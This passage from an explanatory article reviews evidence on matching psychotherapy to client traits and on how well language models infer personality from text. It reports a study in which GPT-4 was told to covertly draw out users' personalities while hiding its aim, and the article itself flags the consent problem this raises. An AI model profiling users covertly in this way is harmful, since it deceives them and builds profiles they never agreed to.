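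The research interviews and assessments may also have helped the mismatched clients. Project MATCH clients went through about eight hours of assessment before treatment and five follow-up interviews within the first 15 months. Heather repeats an anecdote about a client who remembered her interviewer's name but not her therapist's. If this attention was therapeutic, it could have reduced the differences between therapies. The British trial partly tested this explanation, with only three hours of initial assessment and two follow-up interviews, and still found no matches.

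The researchers may also have chosen the wrong traits. Neither trial tested the Big Five, although anger overlaps with neuroticism. Project MATCH accepted only 39% of the people it screened, partly because it excluded those with acute psychosis, no stable home or dependence on most other drugs. Its clients therefore differed less from one another than those in an ordinary clinic, and the trial could have missed a match that depended on severe mental illness.

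The investigators in both trials suggested that single traits might be too simple a basis for matching and that researchers should look at combinations. For instance, the right therapy for someone whose friends drink might depend on how confident that person is about staying sober. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because the 21 attributes in Project MATCH form 210 pairs, and each pair describes fewer clients than either attribute alone. John Finney, another commentator, thought that if matches were that complex, choosing a therapy might remain more of an art than a science.

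Finney also noticed that some of the original predictions contradicted each other. One apparently implied that cognitive-behavioral therapy would work better than motivational therapy for clients with severe psychiatric problems and equally well for the rest. Another implied that motivational therapy would work better for clients who weren't ready to change and equally well for the rest. The two predictions couldn't both come true, because each therapy would have to be better than the other on average, so counting failed hypotheses somewhat exaggerates how badly matching did.

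### How many people a trial needs

The trials may also have been too small. They were very large for psychotherapy research, but interactions between treatments and client traits are much harder to detect than average differences between treatments.

Suppose a trial divides N people equally between two therapies, and their outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Each group has N/2 people, so the standard error of the difference between the groups' average outcomes (how far chance typically throws off the estimate) is √(2/N + 2/N) = 2/√N.

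To estimate an interaction, the researchers must also divide people by a trait, such as high or low anger. They find the difference between therapies in each half and subtract one difference from the other. This uses four groups of N/4 people, so the standard error is √(4/N + 4/N + 4/N + 4/N) = 4/√N. That is twice the standard error for the overall difference between therapies, because the estimate combines more groups and each group is smaller.

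Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so halving one takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction as large as the average difference therefore takes four times the sample. If the interaction is only half as large, the standard error has to be halved again, so the trial needs 16 times the sample.

For example, a trial needs about 500 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.25 standard deviations. To detect an interaction of 0.125 with the same probability, it would need about 8,000, more than four times the number in Project MATCH. Errors in measuring the trait would increase the required number further, because they put some people in the wrong half and make the interaction look smaller.

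But an interaction that small wouldn't justify matching. If one therapy is better by 0.25 on average and the interaction is 0.125, that therapy is better by about 0.31 in one half of the clients and 0.19 in the other, so everyone should receive it. Matching is justified only if the better therapy differs between the halves, and such a reversal is easier to detect. If each half does better by 0.25 in its own best therapy, the interaction is 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.5. This is twice an average difference of 0.25, which offsets the doubled standard error. The UKATT Research Team used this reasoning to argue that their trial could detect a complete reversal as easily as an average difference, and was large enough to detect either at just under 0.25.

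With a reversal of that size, perfect matching would improve the average outcome by about 0.125 standard deviations, because half the people would already be in their better therapy. The British trial therefore had a good chance of detecting any match it tested that would have helped clients by more than this. Low power is a poor explanation for missing benefits that large, though it could well explain missing smaller ones.

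### Centuries of depression trials

Research on depression has the same problem, and its trials are much smaller. *Personalized Psychotherapy for Adult Depression* (2016) combined 41 randomized studies that compared two therapies among depressed patients who shared a characteristic, such as being older or having an addiction. The studies covered 27 characteristics but only 2,741 patients, or about 67 per study.

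The review calculated that detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between therapies would take four studies of each characteristic, and detecting 0.24 standard deviations would take 16. It estimated that gathering enough evidence on all 27 characteristics would take another 326 years for the larger difference and 1,372 years for the smaller one. The smaller difference would take about four times as long because halving the difference quadruples the number of patients needed.

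These estimates apply if researchers keep running small comparisons one after another, and the review calls for more powerful methods instead. The estimates show that the usual trials would take too long to settle whether matching works, but they don't show that it fails.

Three characteristics did have enough evidence to show a significant difference. Cognitive-behavioral therapy did better than other therapies among older adults, university students and people who also had an addiction, by 0.29 to 0.46 standard deviations. Because the same therapy did better in all three groups, these results don't identify anyone who should receive a different one. They also don't show that the therapy's advantage depends on these characteristics, since it might be just as large among other patients.

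### What varying benefits can and can't show

A different kind of analysis gave a more encouraging result in 2022. *Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects in Trials on Psychotherapy of Depression* compared the spread of patients' outcomes in therapy and control groups across 306 trials with 51,853 patients. If therapy lowered everyone's depression score by the same five points, the scores would be just as spread out as a control group's, but if it helped some people much more than others, the spread would usually change. The variance was 9% higher in the therapy groups than in the control groups.

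That implies quite large differences in benefit between patients. If a patient's benefit is unrelated to how they would have done without therapy, the extra variance is the variance of the benefit. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the benefit's standard deviation is then √0.09 = 0.3 times that of the control group's scores. On a scale where those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the benefit would have a standard deviation of 3 points. The analysis estimates 3 to 4 points, depending on the scale, and concludes that there is a sound basis for personalizing psychotherapy.

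However, it compared therapy with control conditions, and matching depends on how one therapy compares with another. Suppose two therapies each lower three patients' depression scores by 1, 4 and 7 points. The same patients might benefit most from both therapies, or different patients might:

| Patient | Benefit from therapy A | Benefit from B, if the same people respond | Benefit from B, if different people respond |
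|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 7 | 7 | 1 |

If the same people respond to both therapies, matching is useless because nobody gains by switching. If different people respond to each, giving each patient the better therapy raises the average benefit from 4 points to 6. The benefits from each therapy vary by the same amount in both cases, so researchers can't tell which is true by comparing the spread of outcomes with a control group's.

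The extra variance could also come more from differences in treatment than from differences between patients. Some people have better therapists than others, and some stop coming after two sessions. Even if different people respond to different therapies, a clinic could match them only if it could measure something before treatment that predicted which therapy each patient would respond to.

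## Later evidence that adapting therapy can help

The argument about matching continued after the alcohol trials. In 2018 a task force of the American Psychological Association recommended that therapists adapt treatment to many client characteristics. For two personality traits, it reported benefits several times as large as the benefit of matching on anger in Project MATCH.

*A new therapy for each patient* (2018) summarizes the task force's findings on nine characteristics: attachment style, coping style, reactance, culture, gender identity, sexual orientation, religion and spirituality, stage of change (how ready someone is to act on a problem), and preferences about therapy. Only the first three are personality traits. The earlier *Compendium of Treatment Adaptations* (Norcross and Wampold, 2013) reported that securely attached clients benefit more from therapy, but that research on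 how to adapt therapy to attachment style was scarcer and less convincing.

For reactance and coping style, the task force had evidence for specific rules, the same two that Beutler had developed:

| Trait | Rule | 2011 meta-analysis | 2018 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Less directive therapy for people who resist direction, more directive therapy for compliant people | 12 studies, 1,102 patients, d = 0.82 | 13 studies, 1,208 patients, d = 0.79 |
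| Coping style | Insight for people who turn inward, practical skills for people who turn outward | 12 studies, 1,291 patients, d = 0.55 | 18 studies, d = 0.60 |

The reactance figures come from *Resistance/Reactance Level* (Beutler, Harwood and colleagues, 2011) and the task force's *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*. An effect of 0.79 means the average well-matched patient did better than about 79% of poorly matched patients. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* found a smaller effect, 0.28, for giving clients the treatment they prefer.

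### How one trial produced a small effect and a large one

More than half of the patients in the 2011 reactance meta-analysis came from Project MATCH. In that trial's own analysis, the match between patients' anger and their therapy explained about 1.3% of the variation in outpatients' sober days, which converts to an effect size of roughly 0.23. Beutler and colleagues estimate that the meta-analysis's effect size of 0.82 corresponds to about 15% of the variation in outcomes.

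Much of the gap seems to come from how researchers decided who was well matched. The meta-analysis compared well-matched patients (resistant people with less directive therapists, or compliant people with directive ones) with poorly matched patients. Researchers usually measured resistance with a questionnaire or by watching sessions. They rated directiveness from what the therapist did or inferred it from the type of therapy.

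Karno and Longabaugh reanalyzed Project MATCH using both ways of measuring directiveness, with anger as the measure of resistance each time. The effect was 0.43 when they inferred directiveness from the assigned therapy, counting cognitive-behavioral therapy as directive and motivational therapy as nondirective. It was 1.16 when they used ratings of how directive each therapist was.

The larger figure may be more accurate, since a rating captures what a therapist did better than the name of a therapy does. But Project MATCH randomly assigned only the therapies, not how directive the therapists were, and a therapist may become more directive because a client is doing badly. If a client argues through every session and keeps drinking, for example, the therapist may respond with more and more instructions. Raters would record a resistant client with a directive therapist, and the bad outcome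 would count as evidence that poor fit does harm, even though the drinking may have caused the directiveness.

In *Less Directiveness by Therapists Improves Drinking Outcomes of Reactant Clients* (2005), Karno and Longabaugh rated both the client's reactance and the therapist's directiveness from videotapes of sessions. This is another problem, because a client who resists a pushy therapist will look more reactant than the same client would with a gentle one. Directive therapists had worse results with clients at medium and high levels of reactance, but directiveness made no difference to clients low in reactance. That gives little reason to match therapists to clients, because if this is right, a clinic could ask all its therapists to be less directive and skip the personality test.

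The 12 samples in the 2011 meta-analysis were also small, ranging from 30 to 169 people, and their effects ranged from 0.14 to 1.40. Small studies produce erratic results, and the striking ones are more likely to be published. Beutler and colleagues also understate the uncertainty, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.69 for the sample of 30. With 30 people, the standard error (2/√N) is about 0.37, so the interval should extend about 0.7 on either side of the estimate and include zero.

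In two of the meta-analysis's samples, all patients were classified as resistant because they had borderline personality disorder, which left no compliant patients for comparison. Those samples could show whether less directive therapy worked better for people with the disorder, but not whether any advantage depended on reactance.

Researchers' commitment to a theory can also affect results without any dishonesty, by influencing which studies they include and how they score them. Beutler developed the theory, led the meta-analysis and co-wrote five of the studies in it, and Karno co-wrote one of those five as well as the Project MATCH reanalyses. The average effect, weighted by sample size, was about 0.91 in the nine samples from studies by Beutler or Karno and about 0.46 in the other three. Those three contain only 190 people and include the two samples with no compliant patients, so the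 comparison is only suggestive. Beutler also led the 2011 meta-analysis of coping style.

### The defenders' reply

Beutler and colleagues argue that ordinary trials can't easily show which treatments suit which patients, because manuals and supervision make therapists behave alike and so remove the variation researchers need. Each named therapy also combines directive and nondirective techniques, so comparing two therapies may miss a match that depends on one technique. Norcross and Wampold add that clinicians already match treatment to the patient's disorder, but that this overlooks the patient's other characteristics.

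The results give them some support. All 12 samples favored the theory, which would be unlikely by chance alone. All but one of the studies also assigned patients to treatments at random, but the Project MATCH ratings show that this doesn't make the therapist's behavior random.

The complaint about named therapies is fair, and it applies to Project MATCH. Researchers could address it with a trial that randomly assigns how directive therapists are, rather than which named therapy they use. Until someone runs that trial, the effect of 0.79 is best read as an upper estimate of the benefit of matching on reactance.

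### Trials that tested personalization directly

Other researchers have tested personalization itself in randomized trials. They decide in advance how to fit treatment to each patient, then give some patients the personalized treatment and others a standard one. *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions* (Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2023) reviewed 17 randomized trials with 7,617 people. Fourteen of them compared personalized treatment with standard treatment. Personalized treatment did better in eight, though in three of those only for some patients. Five found no significant difference, and in one, standard treatment worked better.

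In the nine trials with enough data to combine, which included 5,134 people, personalized treatment had an advantage of 0.22. Without the two trials at high risk of bias, the advantage fell to 0.14 but remained statistically significant. Nye and colleagues calculate that, with this smaller advantage, about one patient in 13 would have a better outcome than under standard treatment. Patients often knew that their treatment was personalized, which may have raised their expectations and improved their scores.

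The advantage depended on what the researchers personalized:

| What they personalized | Trials | Patients | Advantage (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the treatment, such as modules for particular symptoms | 4 | 1,100 | 0.37 |
| Intensity, such as brief help or full psychotherapy | 3 | 3,359 | 0.14 |
| The whole therapy | 2 | 675 | 0.06, not significant |

Choosing a whole therapy for each patient, the approach closest to what Project MATCH studied, had the weakest result. However, both trials of this approach relied on clinicians' informal judgment, so a more systematic method might have done better. Choosing parts of a treatment looks best, but results varied widely across the four trials, and the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.74.

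Very little of this was about personality. The researchers mostly tailored treatment to patients' symptoms, their other disorders, or a clinician's account of what was keeping the problem going. A patient with both panic attacks and depression might get material on both, which makes sense whatever the patient's personality.

The trial that came closest to matching therapy to traits was a follow-up to Kadden's work on alcohol treatment. Kadden and colleagues assigned clients to treatments in advance based on sociopathy and psychiatric severity, which had seemed to matter in the earlier study. Matched clients suffered fewer harmful consequences of drinking, but they didn't have more sober days or fewer days of heavy drinking.

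Li, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents*, found eight studies of young people and combined seven of them, with 1,347 participants. The advantage of personalization was 0.21, close to the 0.22 found in adults. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which combines new data with a starting assumption, and they based that assumption on the adult result. With more neutral assumptions, the estimate hardly changed, but the range of plausible values included zero.

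Here too, the researchers mostly personalized treatment based on practical matters, such as symptom severity, motives for drinking, parents' answers to a questionnaire, or how treatment was going. Tailoring treatment to the individual had an advantage of 0.32, while matching groups of adolescents to treatments had no clear advantage.

One matching study did have encouraging results. Researchers assigned adolescents to a cognitive-behavioral or an interpersonal program according to whether their risk of depression came more from how they thought or from their relationships. Depressive symptoms fell more among those in the program that suited their risks than among those in the other program. Habits of thought are fairly close to personality, so this may be the best prospective evidence for something like trait matching. But the advantage over standard treatment appeared only at the 18-month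 follow-up, not when the programs ended.

Another study used an algorithm to predict how well each adolescent would respond to two treatments, and it found no benefit from matching adolescents to treatments. The two sets of predictions correlated at 0.79, so adolescents predicted to do well in one treatment were mostly predicted to do well in the other. The predictions therefore gave little basis for choosing between the treatments.

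### Matching patients to a therapist's record

The most impressive prospective result comes from matching patients to therapists. Constantino, Boswell and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Matching Therapists to Patients vs Assignment as Usual*, studied 218 patients and 48 therapists. They matched some patients with therapists who had a good record of treating their particular problems and assigned the rest as usual.

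*Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy* describes how researchers measured each therapist's record from at least 15 past cases, and about 28 on average. The patients in those cases had rated themselves before and after treatment in 12 areas of symptoms and daily functioning. The researchers compared the patients' improvement with what a large reference sample would predict for people who had started with similar problems. They classed a therapist as effective in an area if patients' improvement reliably exceeded the prediction, ineffective if it fell short, and neutral otherwise. A therapist could be effective with depression but ineffective with substance abuse, for example.

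Matched patients improved considerably more, with an advantage of 0.75 on the main measure. Constantino's university, UMass Amherst, reported that the benefit was larger among people who identified as racial or ethnic minorities. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from changing which patients each therapist saw, not how the therapist worked.

This is strong evidence that who treats whom can matter, but it doesn't support personality matching. The researchers needed only records of what had worked, not knowledge of whether a patient was anxious by temperament or why a therapist was good with depression. It is also a single trial, and some of the benefit may have come from keeping patients away from therapists who were bad at treating their problem, which doesn't require any subtle fit between two people.

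Clinics can't easily replace outcome records with therapists' own opinions. According to *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy*, therapists are not very accurate about their relative strengths, and when they overestimated their effectiveness, their patients had worse outcomes. A clinic would have to measure outcomes for years before it could match patients with therapists, and researchers don't yet know how practical this is in ordinary care.

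### Predicting which treatment will suit a patient

Project MATCH tested its client attributes mostly one at a time. A computer model can combine dozens of them, which might reveal matches that no single trait would. The best-known method is the Personalized Advantage Index, which predicts how a patient would do in each of two treatments and takes the difference.

*The Personalized Advantage Index* (DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method with data from 154 people with depression, of whom 104 had received medication and 50 cognitive-behavioral therapy. A model predicted the depression score each patient would have at the end of each treatment. If someone's predicted scores were 13 with medication and 9 with therapy, the index would favor therapy by 4 points, since lower scores are better. If the predictions were 11 and 10, the choice of treatment would hardly matter.

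Each patient received only one treatment, so researchers cannot check both predictions. Instead, they look back at a completed trial and compare patients who happened to get the treatment the model would have recommended with those who got the alternative. If the first group finished with milder symptoms, the recommendations look useful.

The index seemed to work by this test. In *Advancing the personalized advantage index (PAI)*, Meinke, Hornstein and colleagues (2024) reviewed 19 articles with 5,699 patients and found an average advantage of 0.32 for people who got their recommended treatment. But they judged every analysis to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the original researchers built and tested their models.

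A common mistake is data leakage, in which information from the patients used to test a model also goes into building it. For example, researchers might have 100 facts about each patient and search the whole sample for those that seem to predict who does better in which treatment. A few will seem to do so by chance. If the researchers then set one patient aside, fit the model to everyone else and predict that patient's outcome, the test is unfair because the patient's data already helped them choose the facts. The chance patterns will therefore appear to predict outcomes again.

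Meinke and colleagues measured how much such mistakes matter by analyzing two German trials of anxiety therapy with two methods. In the traditional method, which allowed leakage, they tested the model on one patient at a time. In the stricter method, they excluded the test patients from every step of building the model and tested it on a fifth of the patients at once, repeating the process 100 times.

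| Trial | Patients | Advantage with the traditional method (d) | With the stricter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANIC-net | 261 | 0.41 | No evident advantage |
| Protect-AD | 614 | 0.25 | No evident advantage |

In PANIC-net, the traditional method made it look as if patients who received the recommended treatment finished 3 points lower on an anxiety scale. This advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected only the leakage and the one-at-a-time testing and kept the rest of the method, and it didn't return when they used more sophisticated models.

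However, these trials were a hard test for the index because both compared versions of the same therapy, in which patients faced the situations they feared. The versions differed in whether a therapist went along in PANIC-net, and in how closely the sessions were spaced in Protect-AD. If patients hardly differed in how much more they gained from one version than the other, even a perfect model would have had almost no differences to predict.

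In *Cross-trial prediction in psychotherapy*, van Bronswijk, Bruijniks and colleagues (2021) studied treatments that differ more, cognitive-behavioral therapy and interpersonal therapy for depression. They used two Dutch trials, with 151 and 200 people, that each compared the two therapies. They built a model in each trial and tested it on the other trial's patients. Within their own trials, the models had shown advantages of 0.57 and 0.20, and only the larger was statistically significant. On the other trial's patients, the advantages were 0.16 and 0.27, and neither was significant. Samples of this size can't rule out a small benefit, but the results don't support an advantage as large as 0.57.

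A larger study suggests that the index may be useful for some patients. Schwartz and colleagues, whose results appear in *Digital and AI-Enhanced Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia*, used the health-care records of 1,379 people who had received cognitive-behavioral or psychodynamic therapy. Among patients held back for testing, those who had received the recommended therapy did no better overall than those who had received the other. But in the half for whom the model predicted the largest benefit, symptoms fell by 53% with the recommended therapy and 38% with the other (d = 0.33). Patients were not randomly assigned to a therapy, so those who got the recommended one may have differed in other ways.

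### Recommendations for real patients

All these studies of the index used data from completed treatments, so they don't show whether patients do better when someone acts on the prediction. In one trial in the review by Nye and colleagues, therapists received an algorithm's recommendations before and during treatment. The researchers found a benefit only among patients for whom the algorithm made a clear recommendation.

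TherapyMatch-D, an English trial, is testing a model that recommends either cognitive-behavioral therapy or person-centered counseling for depression. In earlier data, 62.5% of patients who happened to get the therapy the model recommended improved substantially, compared with 41.7% of those who didn't. The trial randomly assigns whole clinics either to use the model or to choose therapies as usual. In clinics that use the model, patients and clinicians see its recommendation and then decide together.

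The trial had no results as of June 2026, when its registry entry, ISRCTN's *TherapyMatch-D* (2023), was last updated. Recruitment had closed, and the study was due to finish in February 2028. It is also only a pilot. The researchers planned for 216 patients in each group, but the main analysis covers only those for whom the model clearly favors one therapy, which they expected to be about 30%. That leaves roughly 64 in each group, enough to learn whether clinicians follow the recommendations but probably too few to settle whether patients benefit.

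Of the adaptations that researchers have tested in advance, adjusting the amount of treatment has the strongest support. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (2022) compared two ways to choose treatment in a trial with 30 clinicians in four English services. Stratified care, which sends people with more complex problems straight to intensive therapy, had better results than stepped care, which starts most people on brief help and moves them up if it fails. Choosing treatment modules to fit a patient's symptoms also has support, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. One strong trial supports matching patients to therapists based on the therapists' track records.

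Personalizing the human support in online treatment has been less successful. *A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs* (2025), which covers internet-based interventions, found six studies that varied features such as how often a coach made contact, whether contact was by text or telephone, and whether feedback was written for the individual. Only one found better outcomes, though in two of the others personal feedback made people more likely to keep up with the program.

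None of the 17 trials that Nye and colleagues reviewed adapted the therapist's manner, for instance by having therapists be more directive with some patients than with others. Adapting manner would be the nearest clinical equivalent of trait tailoring, and the evidence for it still comes from studies in which researchers scored how well the therapist's manner had matched the patient after therapy was over.

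## How accurately language models infer personality

Tailoring emotional style to personality also depends on whether models can infer traits from what people type. To test this, researchers collect people's writing, have a model score it on the Big Five traits, and compare those scores with the writers' answers to a personality questionnaire.

The test closest to everyday chatbot use comes from ETH Zurich. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained classifiers to place each person at one of three levels on each trait. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the participants lived in the United States and the UK and that the best accuracy was 61%.

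Random guessing among three levels is right a third of the time, but an accuracy of 61% is less impressive if people were not spread evenly over the levels. If 55% of them scored in the middle on some trait, a classifier that called everyone average would be right 55% of the time. The classifiers also beat random guessing only "in multiple cases". One of the clearest was extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. From a baseline of 33%, that would be an accuracy of about 48%.

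News reports differ on which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais lists agreeableness and emotional stability, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism. Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism, so both reports include the trait most relevant to comforting people. RBC-Ukraine also reports that conversations about religion revealed conscientiousness. Longer chat histories made the inferences more accurate.

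The researchers built these classifiers from RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that can't hold a conversation, and trained them on participants' questionnaire results. The study therefore shows that ordinary chats contain some information about personality and that a company willing to survey its users could extract it, but not that ChatGPT picks up this information while helping someone.

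### An imperfect answer key

A questionnaire records how people see themselves. Someone who worries constantly but assumes everyone else does too may report an average level of worry, and a model that rated this person as anxious would score lower for accuracy. Other people's opinions don't establish what someone's personality is either. In Peters and Matz's (2024) *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, friends of 68 Facebook users filled in a short questionnaire about them, and the friends' ratings correlated with the users' own at only about 0.30.

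Short questionnaires add noise to the personality scores that models are tested against. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire with only two questions per trait. Its internal consistency, a measure of how well the questions for a trait agree, ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. If those figures are taken as the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise, the expected correlation for a model that inferred the trait perfectly would be at most their square root, about 0.66 for openness and 0.83 for conscientiousness. Questionnaire noise therefore explains some of the weak results in this field, but noise of this size can't reduce the correlation for an accurate model to near zero.

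### What chatbots can guess unaided

In an early study, Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates of each of 1,000 Facebook users and asked the models to infer the users' Big Five scores. The inferred scores correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, about as well as those of older systems trained specifically for the task. The models achieved much of that accuracy with just 20 updates per user.

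Conversation can reveal more, especially if the model steers it toward personality. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with GPT-4, then had GPT-4 score the transcripts. The average correlation was 0.44 when GPT-4 was told to draw out personality, and 0.22 when it was told only to get to know the person. When it acted as an ordinary helpful assistant, which is how most people encounter chatbots, the average was 0.12, and the correlation for one trait was about zero.

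When GPT-4 was instructed to draw out participants' personalities, it was also instructed to hide that it was doing so. Participants found these conversations as natural and pleasant as the ones in which it was only getting acquainted with them. A company could therefore estimate personality much more accurately by having its chatbot ask the right questions, and users might not notice, which worsens the problem of consent to profiles.

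Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, also guided the conversations, with 20 short chats per person on topics such as a recent mistake. Scores from the chats correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.38 for agreeableness, the lowest of the traits, 0.44 for neuroticism and 0.58 for extraversion, the highest. Only 33 people took part. They rated the chat and questionnaire profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, although the two agreed only moderately. A user's feeling that a chatbot understands them therefore appears to be weak evidence that it has inferred their personality correctly.

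The most favorable results for unaided models come from people talking freely about their lives. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score personality from streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least as closely as other people's ratings usually do, and they predicted daily behavior and mental health. Averaging scores across models worked best. The benchmark for other people's ratings came from other research. University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* notes that the study didn't test the models against the participants' own friends or family.

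Interviews gave much worse results. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, assembled 555 interviews about stressful experiences, 518 of them with complete questionnaires. They tried three models, and no trait's inferred scores correlated with the questionnaire scores above 0.25. In a 2026 follow-up, Zhu and colleagues tried GPT-5 mini on the same interviews and got correlations from −0.09 to 0.16, with neuroticism at −0.03. A lack of text can't explain these results, since the interviews averaged nearly 3,000 words. The researchers suggest that people reveal more when they choose what to talk about than when they answer an interviewer's questions. If so, requests to a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet probably reveal even less.

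*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four small open models on a simpler task, judging whether an essay, Facebook update or Reddit post expressed a given trait. None of the models was consistently reliable, and neuroticism and extraversion were especially hard to judge. Describing the trait in the instructions made the models more likely to label a text as expressing it.

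The newest models in these tests date from 2025. Later models may infer personality more accurately, but they can't detect traits that leave no evidence in a user's messages.

### What training adds

Training a model on questionnaire scores makes its inferences much more accurate. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of their interviews and tested it on the rest, about 104 people. Its predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.72 for conscientiousness in the better of two runs, 0.63 for agreeableness in both runs, and 0.42 and 0.40 for neuroticism. The model still could not infer openness, for which the correlations were slightly negative. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that unaided models did worst and more customized ones did better.

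The high figures may overstate how well the trained model infers personality. The interviews came from five separate studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and each study asked its own questions. A transcript about fighting fires shows which group the speaker belongs to. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could do quite well by learning those averages without detecting anything about the individual. A simpler system's average correlation also fell from 0.31 to 0.27 when the researchers trained it on 414 people instead of 82. They suspect that a setting they hadn't tuned caused the drop, but a system that was learning real signs of personality would normally improve with five times the data.

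### From correlations to wrong guesses

A correlation doesn't say how many users a chatbot would misjudge. Suppose it only has to decide whether someone is above or below the median on a trait, and that both the trait and the model's scores follow a normal distribution. The chance of a correct decision is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. The formula has a geometric explanation. Picture each person as an arrow pointing in a random direction on a flat page. The trait is how far the arrow reaches along one line, and the model's score is how far it reaches along a second line, at an angle whose cosine is r. The model puts the person on the wrong side of the median when the arrow points forward along one line and backward along the other. The share of directions for which this happens is the angle divided by 180 degrees. At r = 0.4 the angle is about 66 degrees, so the model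 is wrong about 37% of the time and right about 63% of the time.

| Source of the estimate | Correlation | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as an ordinary assistant | 0.12 | 54% |
| GPT-4 getting to know the user | 0.22 | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reading Facebook updates | 0.29 | 59% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 mini, neuroticism | 0.42 | 64% |
| GPT-4 drawing out personality | 0.44 | 65% |
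| Trained GPT-4.1 mini, conscientiousness | 0.72 | 76% |

Random guesses would be correct 50% of the time. The hypothetical example of tailoring, in which 70% of guesses are correct, would require a correlation of about 0.59, which few of these studies reached for any trait.

Many of the errors involve people near the median, for whom the label hardly matters, but plenty involve people further from it. With a correlation of 0.4, a model would still rate someone more neurotic than 84% of people as calmer than the median about a third of the time. If a chatbot reserved extra comfort for the fifth of users it rated most neurotic, only about 38% of them would actually belong to the most neurotic fifth.

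The more traits a model infers, the more likely it is to get at least one wrong. If it has a 63% chance of being right about each of the Big Five, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right for about one user in ten.

Correlations also don't reflect errors that shift everyone's score equally. If a model rated every user one point too anxious, the correlation wouldn't change, but a chatbot that acted whenever a score passed a fixed threshold would treat too many people as fragile. Peters and Matz found that both GPT models did overestimate neuroticism, and that they underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness.

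### A bad week or an anxious person

For emotional support, the most important error is mistaking a temporary state for a lasting trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a chatbot's 100 users are high in neuroticism, and that on a given evening 30% of those 20 send a distressed message, compared with 10% of the other 80. The chatbot receives six distressed messages from highly neurotic users and eight from everyone else. If it took distress as a sign of high neuroticism, it would be wrong about eight of the 14 senders, even though highly neurotic users are three times as likely to send such a message.

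More messages make an inference about personality more accurate only if they come from different circumstances. Ten unhappy messages sent during a divorce are mostly evidence of the divorce, not of the person's usual temperament. People may turn to a chatbot for support mainly when something has gone wrong. If so, even a year of conversations would make a calm person look like a worrier, because they would leave out most of the good times that a friend would see.

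*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. Each day for two to three weeks, 108 people recorded a one-minute diary about the day's most significant event and how they felt. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological difficulty, one of which was negative affectivity, which is close to neuroticism. The researchers then averaged the models' scores.

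The participants also rated themselves each evening, and had filled in a questionnaire about their lasting traits at the start. Averaged over the five kinds of difficulty, the models' scores correlated with three things:

| What the models' scores were compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A person's average self-rating over the diary period | 0.42 |
| Daily rises and falls around that average | 0.28 |
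| The questionnaire about lasting traits | 0.28 |

Even when the models had about 15 diaries to judge from, their impression of a person matched how that person had felt during those weeks better than it matched the person's lasting traits. A chatbot judging from one evening has much less evidence. The models could also track day-to-day changes, most accurately for negative affectivity, with a correlation of 0.43. This ability is useful for a chatbot that responds to the user's present state.

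*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compared systems that were given a user's trait with systems that had to infer it from the conversation. Two other models rated how well the replies suited the user on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving the system the trait raised the score by 1.18 points, while having it infer the trait raised the score by 0.47, about 40% as much. The systems adapted readily to extraverted and neurotic users but hardly at all to introverted or emotionally stable ones, even when they were given the trait. The study concludes that the systems mainly mirror visible emotion and energy. Such a system would probably treat the usually calm user with the failed presentation as neurotic.

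Consistent scores on the same text are weak evidence that a model has identified a lasting trait. In a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini scored the same interviews three times, and its trait scores barely changed. That doesn't show it would give similar scores based on what the person said a month later. Matšenas and colleagues list stability over time among the things still to test.

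### Whom the models misread

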